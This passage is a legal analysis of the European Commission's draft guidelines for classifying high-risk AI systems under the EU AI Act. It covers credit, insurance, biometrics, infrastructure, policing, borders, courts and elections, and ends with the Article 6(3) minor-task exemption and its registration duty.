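The guarantor example has a similar problem. If a company director personally guarantees the company's loan and the bank's AI evaluates the director's finances, the Commission treats this as outside point 5(b) because the company is the main beneficiary. But the Act refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons, which is what the bank is evaluating, and contains no test based on who benefits. A lender that relied on this example could find its position hard to defend in court.

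A separate system that sets the interest rate is also not high-risk under the draft guidelines, even if it uses a credit score as an input, but a single system that both scores borrowers and sets their rates is. Lenders might be tempted to split their software to avoid this. The scoring system would remain high-risk, and the pricing system might also be high-risk under paragraph 75, the rule on combined systems. A rate that the borrower can't afford is hard to distinguish from a refusal, so the Commission should explain how the pricing exclusion and paragraph 75 fit together.

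Several neighbouring tools are outside the use:

- a system that values the house or car securing a loan
- a system that tracks the bank's exposure after it has lent the money
- an assistant that helps applicants to fill in the form and plays no part in the assessment

### Fraud checks and capital models

The Act excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" from point 5(b). The European Commission requires fraud detection to be the system's main purpose. A tool that spots forged payslips qualifies for the exclusion, even if the bank later uses its findings when assessing the borrower.

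Checks for money laundering don't qualify for the exception for detecting financial fraud, because the Commission doesn't regard money laundering as financial fraud. Such checks are normally outside point 5(b) anyway, because they don't assess whether someone can repay a loan. They fall within it if the bank links them to a credit assessment and intends the system to do both.

It is unclear how the main-purpose test applies to a fraud detection tool that also produces credit scores as a secondary function. Under paragraph 307, the tool seems to be excluded from the high-risk category because its main purpose is fraud detection. But in paragraph 324, which concerns a different kind of model, the Commission treats a system's main purpose as irrelevant and one listed use as enough to make it high-risk. Until the final text resolves this, the safe course for a bank is to keep the two functions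 in separate systems.

Under paragraph 324, an internal model that a bank uses only to calculate how much capital it must hold against possible losses is not high-risk. But banking law also expects a bank to use its internal ratings in lending, so that it can't show supervisors one view of its borrowers and act on another. An AI system that both calculates capital and scores applicants is high-risk, but if two separate systems do this and one feeds the other, only the scoring system is high-risk. Whether a bank has one system or two depends on the facts of each case.

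The Commission makes two practical concessions to banks. If a bank changes an approved model and tests the new version offline, that version does not count as put into service until the banking supervisor approves it. Older scoring systems lose their protection after a significant design change, and banking law's definition of a material model change, which banks already know well, will be relevant to deciding whether a change is significant.

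### What lenders and consumer groups asked for

Banks and leasing companies want simple statistical models excluded from the definition of an AI system. AFME argues that a static logistic regression isn't an AI system because people choose its variables, it doesn't adapt and anyone can see how it works. Before the draft appeared, Leaseurope, the leasing companies' federation, asked for the definition to exclude long-established statistical models. CDT Europe wants simple models included because of their effect on borrowers.

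AFME argues that even if these models are AI systems, they should not be high-risk. It cites a 2026 European Central Bank opinion that highly explainable models should not be high-risk solely because of their use. That may be a good idea, but it would require a change in the law, which the Commission can't make through guidelines. Annex III lists credit scoring whatever the technique, and the exemption doesn't apply because evaluating a person's finances is profiling.

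Removing simple models from the high-risk class because they are easy to explain would also take away refused borrowers' right under the Act to ask for an explanation. That right applies to certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), published before the draft, calls it essential for accountability and redress because consumers often can't understand the logic behind a score. Data protection law gives a similar right, but mainly where the decision is fully automated.

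AFME's most useful request concerns an AI agent that gathers documents for a credit file, notes what is missing, checks the bank's policies and drafts a memo for a human to review. The agent doesn't score the applicant, recommend an answer or set terms. AFME wants the Commission to confirm that such an agent isn't high-risk merely because it is used in lending. That seems right for the document gathering but is more doubtful for the memo, because a draft that opens with two missed payments can influence a loan officer without recommending anything.

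### Life and health insurance

Point 5(c) of the Act covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance, while the Act's point on credit does not list pricing. The European Commission treats either risk assessment or pricing as enough to make an insurance system high-risk. This includes a system that reviews life insurance applications using age, health and family history, and one that predicts a group's annual medical costs and turns them into a premium. Point 5(c) does not cover car or home insurance.

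Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for European actuaries, expects the guidelines to decide whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act's rules. This slightly overstates the guidelines' role, since the Act already names pricing. The main open question is which actuarial models count as AI, a point the banks also argue.

Pricing systems have no exclusion for fraud detection. A pricing system with a fraud feature stays high-risk, and the feature can avoid that classification only if it is actually a separate system.

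The high-risk insurance use doesn't cover claims handling, or designing new life insurance products without assessing individuals. The Commission admits that a claims decision can affect how much a health policy benefits its holder, but checking a claim is neither risk assessment nor pricing. A patient may not accept this distinction, because a public authority's AI system for assessing applications for healthcare is high-risk under point 5(a), while a private insurer's system for deciding whether to pay for the same treatment is not.

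The Commission also includes private long-term care insurance and, in paragraph 317, personal pension products, because they can greatly affect someone's livelihood in old age. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, objects that point 5(c) doesn't mention pensions and that guidelines can't add them. The objection is persuasive. Long-term care insurance is a kind of health insurance, but many personal pensions are savings products that provide no insurance. Paragraph 314 even excludes insurance-based investment products, which are often closer to life insurance than a pension is. If the Commission wants pensions in Annex III, it can propose adding them by delegated act, to which Parliament and the Council could object.

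## Testing uses in biometrics, infrastructure and public authority

The other five areas of Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Some uses in these areas come close to practices that Article 5 of the Act bans, so a provider should check the bans first. The European Commission says in paragraph 126 of the classification draft that if a system meets all the conditions of a ban, there is no need to ask whether it is high-risk.

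Annex III lists uses in biometrics, law enforcement and migration only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". The Commission treats this phrase as a reminder that a high-risk classification doesn't make a use lawful. That is more sensible than the literal reading, under which a system would escape the high-risk requirements wherever its use was unlawful, and its classification could differ between countries.

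### Remote identification and verification

Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Biometric data come from a person's body or movements, and include faces, voices, ways of walking and typing rhythms. Software that follows a red scarf from camera to camera doesn't use biometric data, and neither does a number-plate reader.

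Biometric identification can be high-risk outside policing and public places. A broadcaster's tool that finds politicians in its archive by their faces is high-risk, and so is a system that identifies a burglar from a camera on private land.

Annex III excludes biometric verification, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be. Examples are unlocking a phone with a face and comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on their identity card.

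Deciding whether people are actively involved is often harder. Under paragraph 140, they have to take part consciously, so telling them about the system is not enough. A passenger who walks up to a face scanner instead of showing a metro ticket is taking part, but one who passes under a ceiling camera is not.

The Commission interprets active involvement broadly. In one example, a public authority fences off part of a city square for an event and compares visitors' faces with a list of terrorism suspects. The Commission considers the visitors actively involved because they have to stand in a marked zone and face the scanner. In another example, cameras scan people as they walk down a corridor to a concert without stopping. The Commission counts those who registered for the system as taking part, but the cameras must also scan people who didn't register, because otherwise staff couldn't turn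 them away.

The city square example is hard to reconcile with paragraph 136, where an airport passport gate becomes a remote identification system if it also checks faces against a criminal database. In both cases, people stand in front of a scanner. The difference may be that travellers expect only a passport check, whereas notices have told visitors to the square about the biometric check. But the classification would then depend largely on notices, which the Commission says are not enough.

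The ban on live facial recognition by the police uses the same definition of remote identification, so a check that actively involves the person also falls outside the ban. On the Commission's reading, police could screen everyone who enters a fenced-off square without meeting the ban's strict exceptions. Data protection law would still apply, but the final text should at least limit the example to places that people can reasonably avoid.

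### Banned and high-risk biometric uses

| | Banned | High-risk | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Police match faces live in a public street, outside the exceptions | Police match faces in recordings; a stadium identifies offenders after a match | A phone recognises its owner |
| Categorisation | Software infers individuals' religion or sexual orientation from their faces | Software infers a patient's stage of disease from their walk | A vending machine estimates a customer's age |
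| Emotion recognition | An employer tracks its workers' moods | A call centre detects anger in customers' voices | A car detects that its driver is drowsy |

The ban on remote identification covers only live use by or for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. It has three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, preventing threats to life or terrorist attacks, and searching for suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. A system used under an exception is high-risk.

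Article 26(10) adds rules on how the police may use the system to search recordings. They need no special authorisation to identify a robber by comparing a face from camera footage with police records, if objective facts link that person to the crime. To trace a known suspect's movements through footage, they need authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions the courts can review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours of starting. They may never run facial recognition on everyone in a weekend's city-centre footage in the hope of finding an offender.

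The Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. For a police system already in service by that date, they apply from August 2030 unless the system changes significantly. National law and EU rules on police data continue to apply in the meantime.

The Act bans biometric categorisation systems that infer someone's race, politics, union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life. The European Commission concludes that the high-risk class mainly covers the remaining sensitive traits, which are ethnic origin, genetic data and health. Age and gender do not count as sensitive, so a system that guesses shoppers' gender to choose advertisements falls under neither the ban nor the high-risk class.

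The Commission doesn't explain how to tell race from ethnic origin. One of its high-risk examples is an airport camera system that sorts passengers by ethnic origin, which it infers from their faces and the way they walk. The same system would be illegal if it inferred race. Data protection law treats "racial or ethnic origin" as a single category, and a camera can hardly distinguish the two, so a provider that relied on this example would be taking a serious risk.

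The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools has an exception for medical and safety purposes, and systems used under that exception are high-risk. Call-centre software that detects anger in customers' voices is also high-risk, but an employer who used it to judge its own staff's mood would be breaking the law. Emotion recognition has to use biometric data, so software that analyses the tone of a written complaint doesn't count. A text-only AI companion doesn't count either, but one that infers its user's emotions from voice or video calls may be high-risk.

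The Commission also includes a smartwatch that uses heart rate and voice to tell its owner whether they seem sad or bored. This example is likely to cause debate in the wearables industry, according to *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, a report from the German technology news site heise online. Manufacturers could reasonably object that a watch that reports only to its owner is a small threat, and that the Commission doesn't treat software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker's own use as high-risk. Their objection is to the legislation, because the recruitment use depends on an employer choosing people, while point 1(c) has no condition about who sees the result.

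A watch that measures stress instead of mood might not count as emotion recognition. In its examples on lie detectors, the Commission says that sensors monitoring police officers' "fatigue or stress levels" for health and safety reasons are not emotion recognition. Recital 18 of the Act lists pain and fatigue as physical states but doesn't mention stress, so the final guidelines should clarify whether stress is one too.

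Biometrics is also the only area of Annex III in which a provider may need a notified body, as the European Union's legislators confirm in recital 43 of the Omnibus. The Commission overstates this requirement in paragraph 379 when it says that these systems "will be subject to a third-party conformity assessment", because Article 43(1) lets a provider assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Until those standards exist, however, providers will still need a third-party assessment.

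### Which networks and operators count

Point 2 covers AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services, telecoms networks and the domain name system. Railways are not on the list, although AI in rail systems may fall under the product route. The European Commission also leaves out oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations.

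Under paragraph 190, a system is high-risk only if the operator using it is a "critical entity". Member states identify these entities under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. A small waterworks that its government has not identified as critical could therefore use the same pressure monitor as a large one without the high-risk rules applying.

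The Commission's reading of the Act is generous. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, and that definition covers whatever is necessary to provide an essential service, whether or not a government has named the operator. Under the Commission's reading, operators know where they stand, but suppliers have to classify a product before they sell it and may not know which customers are critical entities. The Commission answers that an operator can require compliance in its tender documents without revealing its status. A supplier that sells to a range of utilities would be wise to build for the high-risk rules from the start.

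### Safety components in infrastructure

Paragraph 184 limits safety components to AI systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting danger or triggering a safe stop. Fire alarm controls in a cloud data centre, water pressure sensors and a system that spots vehicles too heavy for a weak bridge all qualify. Tools that forecast electricity demand and tools used solely for cybersecurity don't.

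Several of the examples conflict. The Commission says that detecting worn parts is a safety function if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm, but it excludes predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines. The main reason it gives is that other safeguards remain in place. For roads, it adds that the network can function without the tool. Yet it describes the bridge system as "not needed for managing bridges and quays" and still counts it as a safety component.

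The draft guidelines list software that detects anomalies in electricity grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, and as not high-risk when a human operator checks the anomalies to improve decision-making. Most grid operators would probably say that their software fits both descriptions. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's principle that human review doesn't change a system's class.

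The Omnibus's new definition of a safety component changes less here than operators might hope. Its focus on intended purpose supports excluding tools that only save money or energy. But EU legislators kept the failure test, which covers any component whose failure would be dangerous. The Commission applies that test to products but leaves it out of paragraph 184.

An AI system that changes traffic lights only to shorten queues has no safety purpose, but an error that showed green in both directions could kill someone. The Commission classifies a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk because, it says, the system protects the "physical integrity" of the traffic management system. That is a strange way to describe preventing a crash, and the failure test gives a simpler reason for the classification.

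The Commission excludes a tool that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, although the failure test might also cover it. The Commission accepts that an error in such a tool could disrupt supply, but considers the link to harm indirect. Recital 55 of the Act gives some support for requiring a direct link, but it also refers to the consequences of failure, so an operator shouldn't assume that a tool is outside point 2 just because its purpose is efficiency.

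### Police, prosecutors and those who act for them

Point 6 covers five uses by law enforcement authorities, by others on their behalf, or by EU bodies such as Europol that support them.

| Listed use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of becoming a victim | A tool that scores the danger to a victim of domestic violence | A forecast of overcrowding at an event |
| Lie detection | Software that reads facial expressions during an interrogation | A tool that compares how examiners interpret polygraph results |
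| Reliability of evidence | A check for whether a video is a deep fake | Image enhancement; matching a bullet to a weapon |
| Risk of offending | A reoffending score for parole decisions | A map of likely burglaries |
| Profiling in criminal cases | A tool that singles out suspects from witness descriptions and personal data | A tool that links burglaries by method |

The European Commission's draft guidelines define a law enforcement authority by what it does. Police, prosecutors, probation services, prisons and criminal courts count when they perform law enforcement tasks. A customs office counts when it investigates smuggling as a crime, but not when it checks import duties. Systems used exclusively for national security are outside the Act. A system sold to both the police and an intelligence agency is high-risk, but the agency has no duties as a deployer.

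A private company acts on behalf of an authority if the authority delegates work to it or asks for its help in specific cases. An accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under point 6. Similar software would be high-risk if the police used it to profile suspects. This distinction follows the wording of the Act, though it may make little difference to a customer whom the firm reports to the authorities.

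The Act bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if those predictions are based solely on profiling or personality traits. A prediction can be high-risk instead of illegal if it supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. One of the Commission's examples is a score for how likely a young detainee is to reoffend. The Commission treats the detention itself as providing the necessary facts, but this is a weak basis because police can detain people who turn out to have done nothing. The final text should require facts about the offence, not just about the detention.

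In another example, a system monitors online posts and flags people as potential extremists, partly by predicting their behaviour. The Commission explains why this isn't illegal social scoring but doesn't discuss the ban on predicting crime, which seems the more obvious problem if the only evidence is how someone writes and whom they know.

Crime maps are outside point 6 as long as they don't profile individuals, which fits the text's reference to natural persons. But a system that gives a neighbourhood a high "criminality score" can still lead to more police stops for everyone who lives there, and the high-risk rules will not require anyone to test it for bias.

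### Asylum, visas and borders

Point 7 covers lie detectors, assessments of the risk a traveller poses, help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and the detection or identification of people. The user must be a competent public authority, an EU body or someone acting on an authority's behalf.

For risk assessments, the European Commission looks at whether the output concerns an identifiable person. Statistics on how many visitors from each route overstay are not high-risk, but applying them to a named traveller is. Similarly, a system that recommends testing everyone on a flight for a disease falls outside the high-risk use, but one that selects particular passengers for testing falls within it.

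This approach leaves a gap for vehicles. A system that flags a named driver because a journey took unusually long is high-risk, but one that flags only the car is not, even if border guards routinely check the passengers of every flagged car. A provider could therefore avoid the high-risk class by making the alert refer to the car instead of the driver, although the people in the car would likely have the same experience.

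A system that detects forged passports does not fall under the identification use in Annex III, which excludes the verification of travel documents. The same system is high-risk when an authority uses it to help decide whether someone qualifies for a visa or asylum. A system that detects people can also be high-risk without using biometric data. A thermal camera that finds hikers lost in a forest is not high-risk, but one that alerts a border patrol to people crossing the border is. If a provider offers the camera for both uses, it is high-risk.

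The Commission classifies lie detectors for border interviews as high-risk and says they are not banned as such, despite citing "documented risks of inaccuracy and bias". Tools meant to detect criminal intent from a traveller's gaze may be illegal under the ban on predicting crime. The ban on live facial recognition applies to police use in the airport's common areas and in the street outside, but it doesn't apply at passport control, because the Commission doesn't consider a border crossing point publicly accessible.

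### Helping judges and clerks

Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The Act joins these two tasks with "and", but the European Commission treats either as enough for a system to be covered, as it does for several uses in employment.

A system that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk, even for small claims. Transcribing hearings, removing names from judgments and assigning cases by workload are clerical tasks and fall outside this high-risk category. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, but the parties' lawyers are not, so a law firm's AI research tool is not high-risk under it.

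Legal search tools are the hardest to classify. A system that analyses the facts of a case and selects relevant precedents is high-risk. A case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results is exempt, because the Commission considers this a narrow procedural task. But if a judge types the facts of a case into such a database, it will do much the same work as the high-risk system. The provider should decide whether to offer the database for that purpose and state the decision in the instructions.

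The rules also cover arbitration and other ways of settling disputes out of court, if the outcome has legal effects for at least one party. Mediation is usually not covered because the parties choose whether to agree.

### Influencing votes and organising campaigns

Under point 8(b), a system is high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, and people are directly exposed to its output. How people vote includes whether they vote at all. The European Commission's examples are software that targets political advertisements, a chatbot that argues for a candidate, and an app that recommends the party closest to a voter's views. Such an app may not be an AI system if it uses only a fixed questionnaire and scoring rules.

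Software that schedules rallies or predicts which past donors will give again is outside the high-risk election category because voters don't see its output. A tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and publish is also outside it. Voters eventually see those slogans, but the Commission treats the tool as preparing material rather than delivering it.

A social media feed that happens to recommend political posts is not high-risk, because influencing votes is not its purpose. The Commission is less clear about general chat assistants, which it excludes from the high-risk category if they have "sufficient safeguards", such as refusing to give voting advice. This suggests that an assistant without such safeguards might be high-risk, even if its provider never meant it to influence anyone. BSA complains that the Commission expects providers to block high-risk uses. That complaint was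 overstated for the general principles, but it is better supported in the case of chat assistants.

### A station camera system that gains face matching

Suppose a private railway company installs ceiling cameras that count passengers, so that staff can open more exits when a station fills up. The system detects people without identifying them or using biometric data, so it isn't high-risk under point 1. Point 2 doesn't list railways, and point 6 doesn't list predicting overcrowding. The company could also use the system to follow a lost child's blue jacket without making it high-risk. But if the system used faces and movements to detect anger in the crowd, that would be emotion recognition and therefore high-risk.

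A year later, the company adds face matching to find people it has banned from its stations. The system compares faces with a database as passengers walk past, so it is high-risk under point 1(a), even if there are signs at the entrances. If the vendor sells face matching as a new version, the vendor has to classify and assess that version. If the company adds it to a product sold only for counting, the company becomes the provider. The company also needs a legal basis under data protection law, which restricts the use of biometric data to identify people.

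The ban on live identification doesn't apply while the company acts only for itself. If the police ask it to look for a suspect on the live cameras, it acts on their behalf in a publicly accessible place, and the search is illegal unless it meets the conditions of an exception. After a robbery, the police could compare the robber's recorded face with their own database without special authorisation, but once Article 26(10) applies, they would need authorisation to trace the identified suspect through the company's recordings.

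If the version with face matching is on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards, the company can keep using it for its own list without any high-risk duties. The ban on live police searches already applies to systems of any age.

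## Claiming the exemption for minor tasks

Some systems with a listed use do only a small part of the work, such as putting job applications into the right folder. Article 6(3) exempts such a system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, sets out four conditions, and a system must meet at least one of them:

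- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a listed use.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk under the product route, because Article 6(3) is an exception only to Article 6(2). If emergency triage software is high-risk as a medical device, it remains so even if its provider shows that it performs a minor task.

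Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify (Freshfields). If a system qualifies, none of Chapter III's duties for high-risk systems apply to its provider or deployers.

### How the Commission reads the four conditions

Recital 53 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*) gives examples for each condition. The European Commission adds more in its draft classification guidelines.

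| Condition | Examples in Recital 53 | Exempt in the draft | Not exempt in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Classifying incoming documents; detecting duplicates | Filing visa documents in fixed folders; flagging incomplete forms | Scoring documents or labelling them "useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Polishing the language of a drafted document | Flagging contradictions; linking conclusions to the evidence | Proposing a substantially different solution |
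| Detecting decision patterns | Checking whether a teacher departed from a grading pattern | Auditing officials' completed eligibility checks | Evaluating the recruiters who made the decisions |
| Preparatory task | Indexing, searching, translating | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A system performing a narrow procedural task may rearrange information but not assess its value. A visa tool, for example, may scan documents, make them searchable and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it ranks or hides documents, comments on the applicant's credibility or suggests what the officer should do next.

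Under the second condition, the AI may only refine the result of an activity that a person has already finished. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* also highlights this limit. The Commission points out that the legislators wrote "improve" and not "review", and adds that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position.

Yet the Commission also exempts tools that flag errors in finished work, which goes further than the recital's example about language. An official who learns that a refusal contradicts the file may well reverse it, which would greatly change the applicant's position. The two statements are consistent only if the reversal counts as the official's act rather than the system's, and the Commission should say so in the final text.

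The condition on past decisions gives AI a larger role, because its output can lead a person to change a decision. The Commission requires that the human assessment be complete, that the system only compare it with earlier decisions, and that a person properly review any discrepancy. A proper review covers the original evidence as well as the AI's finding, so the system must give information about the discrepancy, not just flag it.

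A preparatory task has to come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. Paragraph 108 allows a preparatory system to supply only "a general input or factor", not a recommendation or evaluation of the case. An input can be "general" and still include facts about an individual, because the Commission exempts the CV database described earlier, which holds facts about each applicant. A better test of whether an input is allowed is whether it contains a judgement.

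The Commission omits translation from its summary of the recital's examples of preparatory tasks. It should restore the example, which helps to classify the module discussed earlier that translates Polish applications into English. That module can be exempt on its own, but the rule on combined systems could still make it high-risk if it feeds a system that ranks applicants.

### Comparing the narrow reading with the Act

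Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be "narrower than many providers anticipate". Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. William Fry considers this narrow approach appropriate.

The most important restriction is in paragraph 88, where the Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, concludes that there appears to be no general exemption for systems that pose little risk. For example, if an adult education centre used AI to rank applicants for a free evening pottery class, the system would be high-risk even though rejection would do applicants little harm, because admission is a listed use and ranking meets none of the conditions.

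The supplier of that system could argue that it is exempt even if it meets none of the conditions in Article 6(3). The article exempts systems that pose no significant risk, "including" those that don't materially influence decisions, which implies that there are other ways to qualify. Recital 53 mentions one, where a system doesn't harm the protected interests "substantially". Article 6(3) also states that the exemption applies where a system meets a condition, but not that it applies only then.

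But the rest of Article 6 supports the Commission's reading. Article 6(6) allows the Commission to add or modify conditions by delegated act if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of listed systems that pose no significant risk. It would hardly need that power if any provider could already claim the exemption by showing that its system was harmless. The Act also requires providers to register the condition they rely on, and the entry has no place for any other reason. The pottery software is therefore probably high-risk as the law stands, and a delegated act would be the right way to change that.

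The Commission's argument is weaker when it uses material influence to deny the exemption, because under the wording of Article 6(3), meeting one of the four conditions is enough. In paragraph 88, the Commission says there is no separate assessment of risk beyond those conditions, but it also wants providers to read them in light of the rule that a system should not materially influence the outcome. Strong influence can therefore count against a provider that meets a condition, even though a lack of influence doesn't help a provider that meets none.

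Still, words like "narrow" and "preparatory" need some test, and Recital 53 presents all four conditions as situations in which a system may have no material influence. Using material influence as the test works badly only for the condition on past decisions, because an audit is of little use if it can never lead anyone to change a decision.

### Profiling applicants and recruiters

Profiling has three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of an individual. An AI system always involves automated processing, so a provider only has to check the other two. The European Commission gives the example of a customs system that assesses whether goods are likely to break import rules. It uses information about the companies involved but evaluates consignments, not people, so it isn't profiling. Sorting people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily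 profiling either, if the system draws no conclusions about them.

A system that has a listed use and profiles people is high-risk, even if the profiling is minor or the system plays only a small part in the decision. Sullivan, a commentator quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, says this "matters enormously for HR systems" and credit decisions. Profiling doesn't make an unlisted use high-risk, so a film service can profile its viewers without being classified as high-risk.

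A system also loses the exemption if it profiles someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. It could meet the condition on past decisions, but because it profiles the interviewers, it is not exempt.

That system is hard to distinguish from the one in Recital 53 that checks a teacher's grading. Performance at work and behaviour are both personal aspects, and a teacher's grading involves both. If every such check were profiling, the legislators' own example would not qualify for the exemption. The most sensible distinction is between checking decisions and judging the person who made them. Under that distinction, an exempt system could report that six essays received lower marks than similar ones, but not that the teacher is harsh or unreliable.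 The Commission mentions the teacher example without explaining how it fits with the rule that systems that profile people cannot be exempt. The final text should explain this.

### Four tools for recruiters

Suppose a vendor sells four AI tools to HR departments. All four deal with applications or hiring decisions, so the vendor assumes that each falls under recruitment and selection in point 4(a) of Annex III and looks for an exemption.

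A file sorter puts scanned certificates, typed CVs and video introductions into separate folders. If it only reads the file extension, it follows a rule that a person wrote and probably isn't an AI system. If it has learned to recognise certificates, it is an AI system that performs a narrow procedural task, so it is exempt. It would lose the exemption if it moved poor scans to a folder that recruiters never open, because it would then be filtering out applicants, or if it were the first stage of a system that ranks applicants.

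A tool that corrects the grammar and tone of a recruiter's finished interview notes is exempt because it improves completed human work. This use is very close to the recital's example. The exemption applies even if the employer hasn't chosen a candidate yet, because only the notes have to be complete.

The tool would not qualify as improving finished work if it changed the meaning of the recruiter's notes, for example by turning the observation "paused before answering the budget question" into "lacks financial knowledge", a judgement the recruiter never made. A tool that wrote the notes itself from a recording would not qualify on this ground either, because there would be no finished work to improve. It might still be preparatory if it only transcribed the interview, since the recital mentions speech processing, but not if it picked out the candidate's strengths.

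**A decision checker** reviews last year's hiring decisions and reports inconsistencies, such as one office rejecting applicants with foreign degrees while another interviewed similar people. The Commission exempts a nearly identical tool that audits anonymised data, including CV scores and interview notes. Profiling would rule out the exemption, but it requires personal data, so a tool that uses only anonymous data avoids it. If the tool ranked named recruiters by consistency, it would be profiling them. It would also fall under a second listed use, evaluating workers' performance (point 4(b)).

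Using the checker on a current vacancy is riskier. The Commission seems to accept that a tool can meet the condition before recruitment is over if the recruiter has finished the relevant assessment. But to report that a rejected applicant resembles people the company usually interviews, the tool has to compare the applicant's qualities with theirs, which looks like profiling. The tool also comes close to inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment, which paragraph 101 rules out. A vendor that wants to rely on the exemption should limit the tool to closed vacancies.

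**A suitability summariser** reads each application and writes something like "strong technical background, little leadership experience, good fit overall". It is high-risk because it makes a value judgement about an individual, which is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and it has no finished human assessment to improve or check. It also profiles the candidate. As with the ranking software, it would still be high-risk if a recruiter read every application.

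The vendor could limit the tool to filling in the same factual fields for every candidate, such as employers, dates and languages, which would make it resemble the exempt CV database. A free-text summary of the facts is harder to defend as exempt because the AI selects which facts to include, and leaving out a candidate's last job could keep them from getting an interview. The tool might also qualify if it only shortened a full assessment that a recruiter had already written, without changing the conclusion.

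### Writing the assessment and registering the system

Under Article 6(4), a provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The Article doesn't specify the contents, but the European Commission lists four items in paragraph 115. For the language corrector, they might read as follows:

- **Intended purpose:** correcting grammar and tone in finished interview notes
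- **Listed use:** recruitment and selection, under point 4(a) of Annex III
- **Condition and reasons:** the tool improves finished human work, because the recruiter has already written the notes and their meaning stays the same
- **No profiling:** the tool evaluates the wording of the notes and not the candidate

The provider must hand over the assessment when a national authority asks for it. The authority can also evaluate the system itself, and a wrong classification can lead to a fine.

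The provider must also register the system in an EU database under Article 49(2). Annex VIII requires the entry to include the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the condition the provider relies on, and whether the system is still on the market. The provider must keep the entry up to date.

The draft's CV database example could confuse providers. The Commission describes the database as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. Paragraph 104 allows a provider to rely on both conditions if a procedural task comes before the assessment, but the Commission should still correct the example because vendors may copy it into their own entries.

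An exempt system needs a written assessment and registration, while a system outside the listed uses needs neither. The Commission treats software that sends applicants an acknowledgement email as exempt, so its vendor would have to register it. That seems unnecessary, because the Commission says in paragraph 245 that the listed use concerns the substance of the recruitment process, and an acknowledgement has no bearing on that.

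The duty to document the assessment starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for listed uses. The Omnibus did not postpone Section 5 of Chapter III, which contains the registration duty in Article 49, but a provider can hardly be required to register a conclusion under Article 6(3) before Article 6 applies. Tools already on the market by then probably need no assessment, because the Act requires it before a system is placed on the market. This isn't certain, because the transition rule in Article 111(2) mentions only high-risk systems.

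### How registration survived the Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed ending registration for exempt systems. The proposal would have removed the duty from Article 6(4) and deleted Article 49(2), according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* and William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), which quotes the new wording. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and give them to authorities on request.

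In February 2026, 60 civil society organisations, public authorities and individuals wrote to the legislators to oppose the change. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that signed the letter, argues in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that authorities would find it harder to identify risky systems. It cites the Commission's own estimate that a company would save only about €100. The argument is strong because, without a register, an authority would have to learn of a system some other way before it could ask for the assessment, and a provider that had wrongly exempted itself would have no reason to come forward.

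The legislators kept registration, which the European Union calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in recital 22 of the Omnibus. But they shortened the entry by deleting points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B. Point 7 required a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was on the market, in service or otherwise available. The *Annex VIII* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows the old wording.

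Without point 9, a national authority can't tell from the entry whether an exempt system is available in its own country. Providers of high-risk systems still have to give that information.

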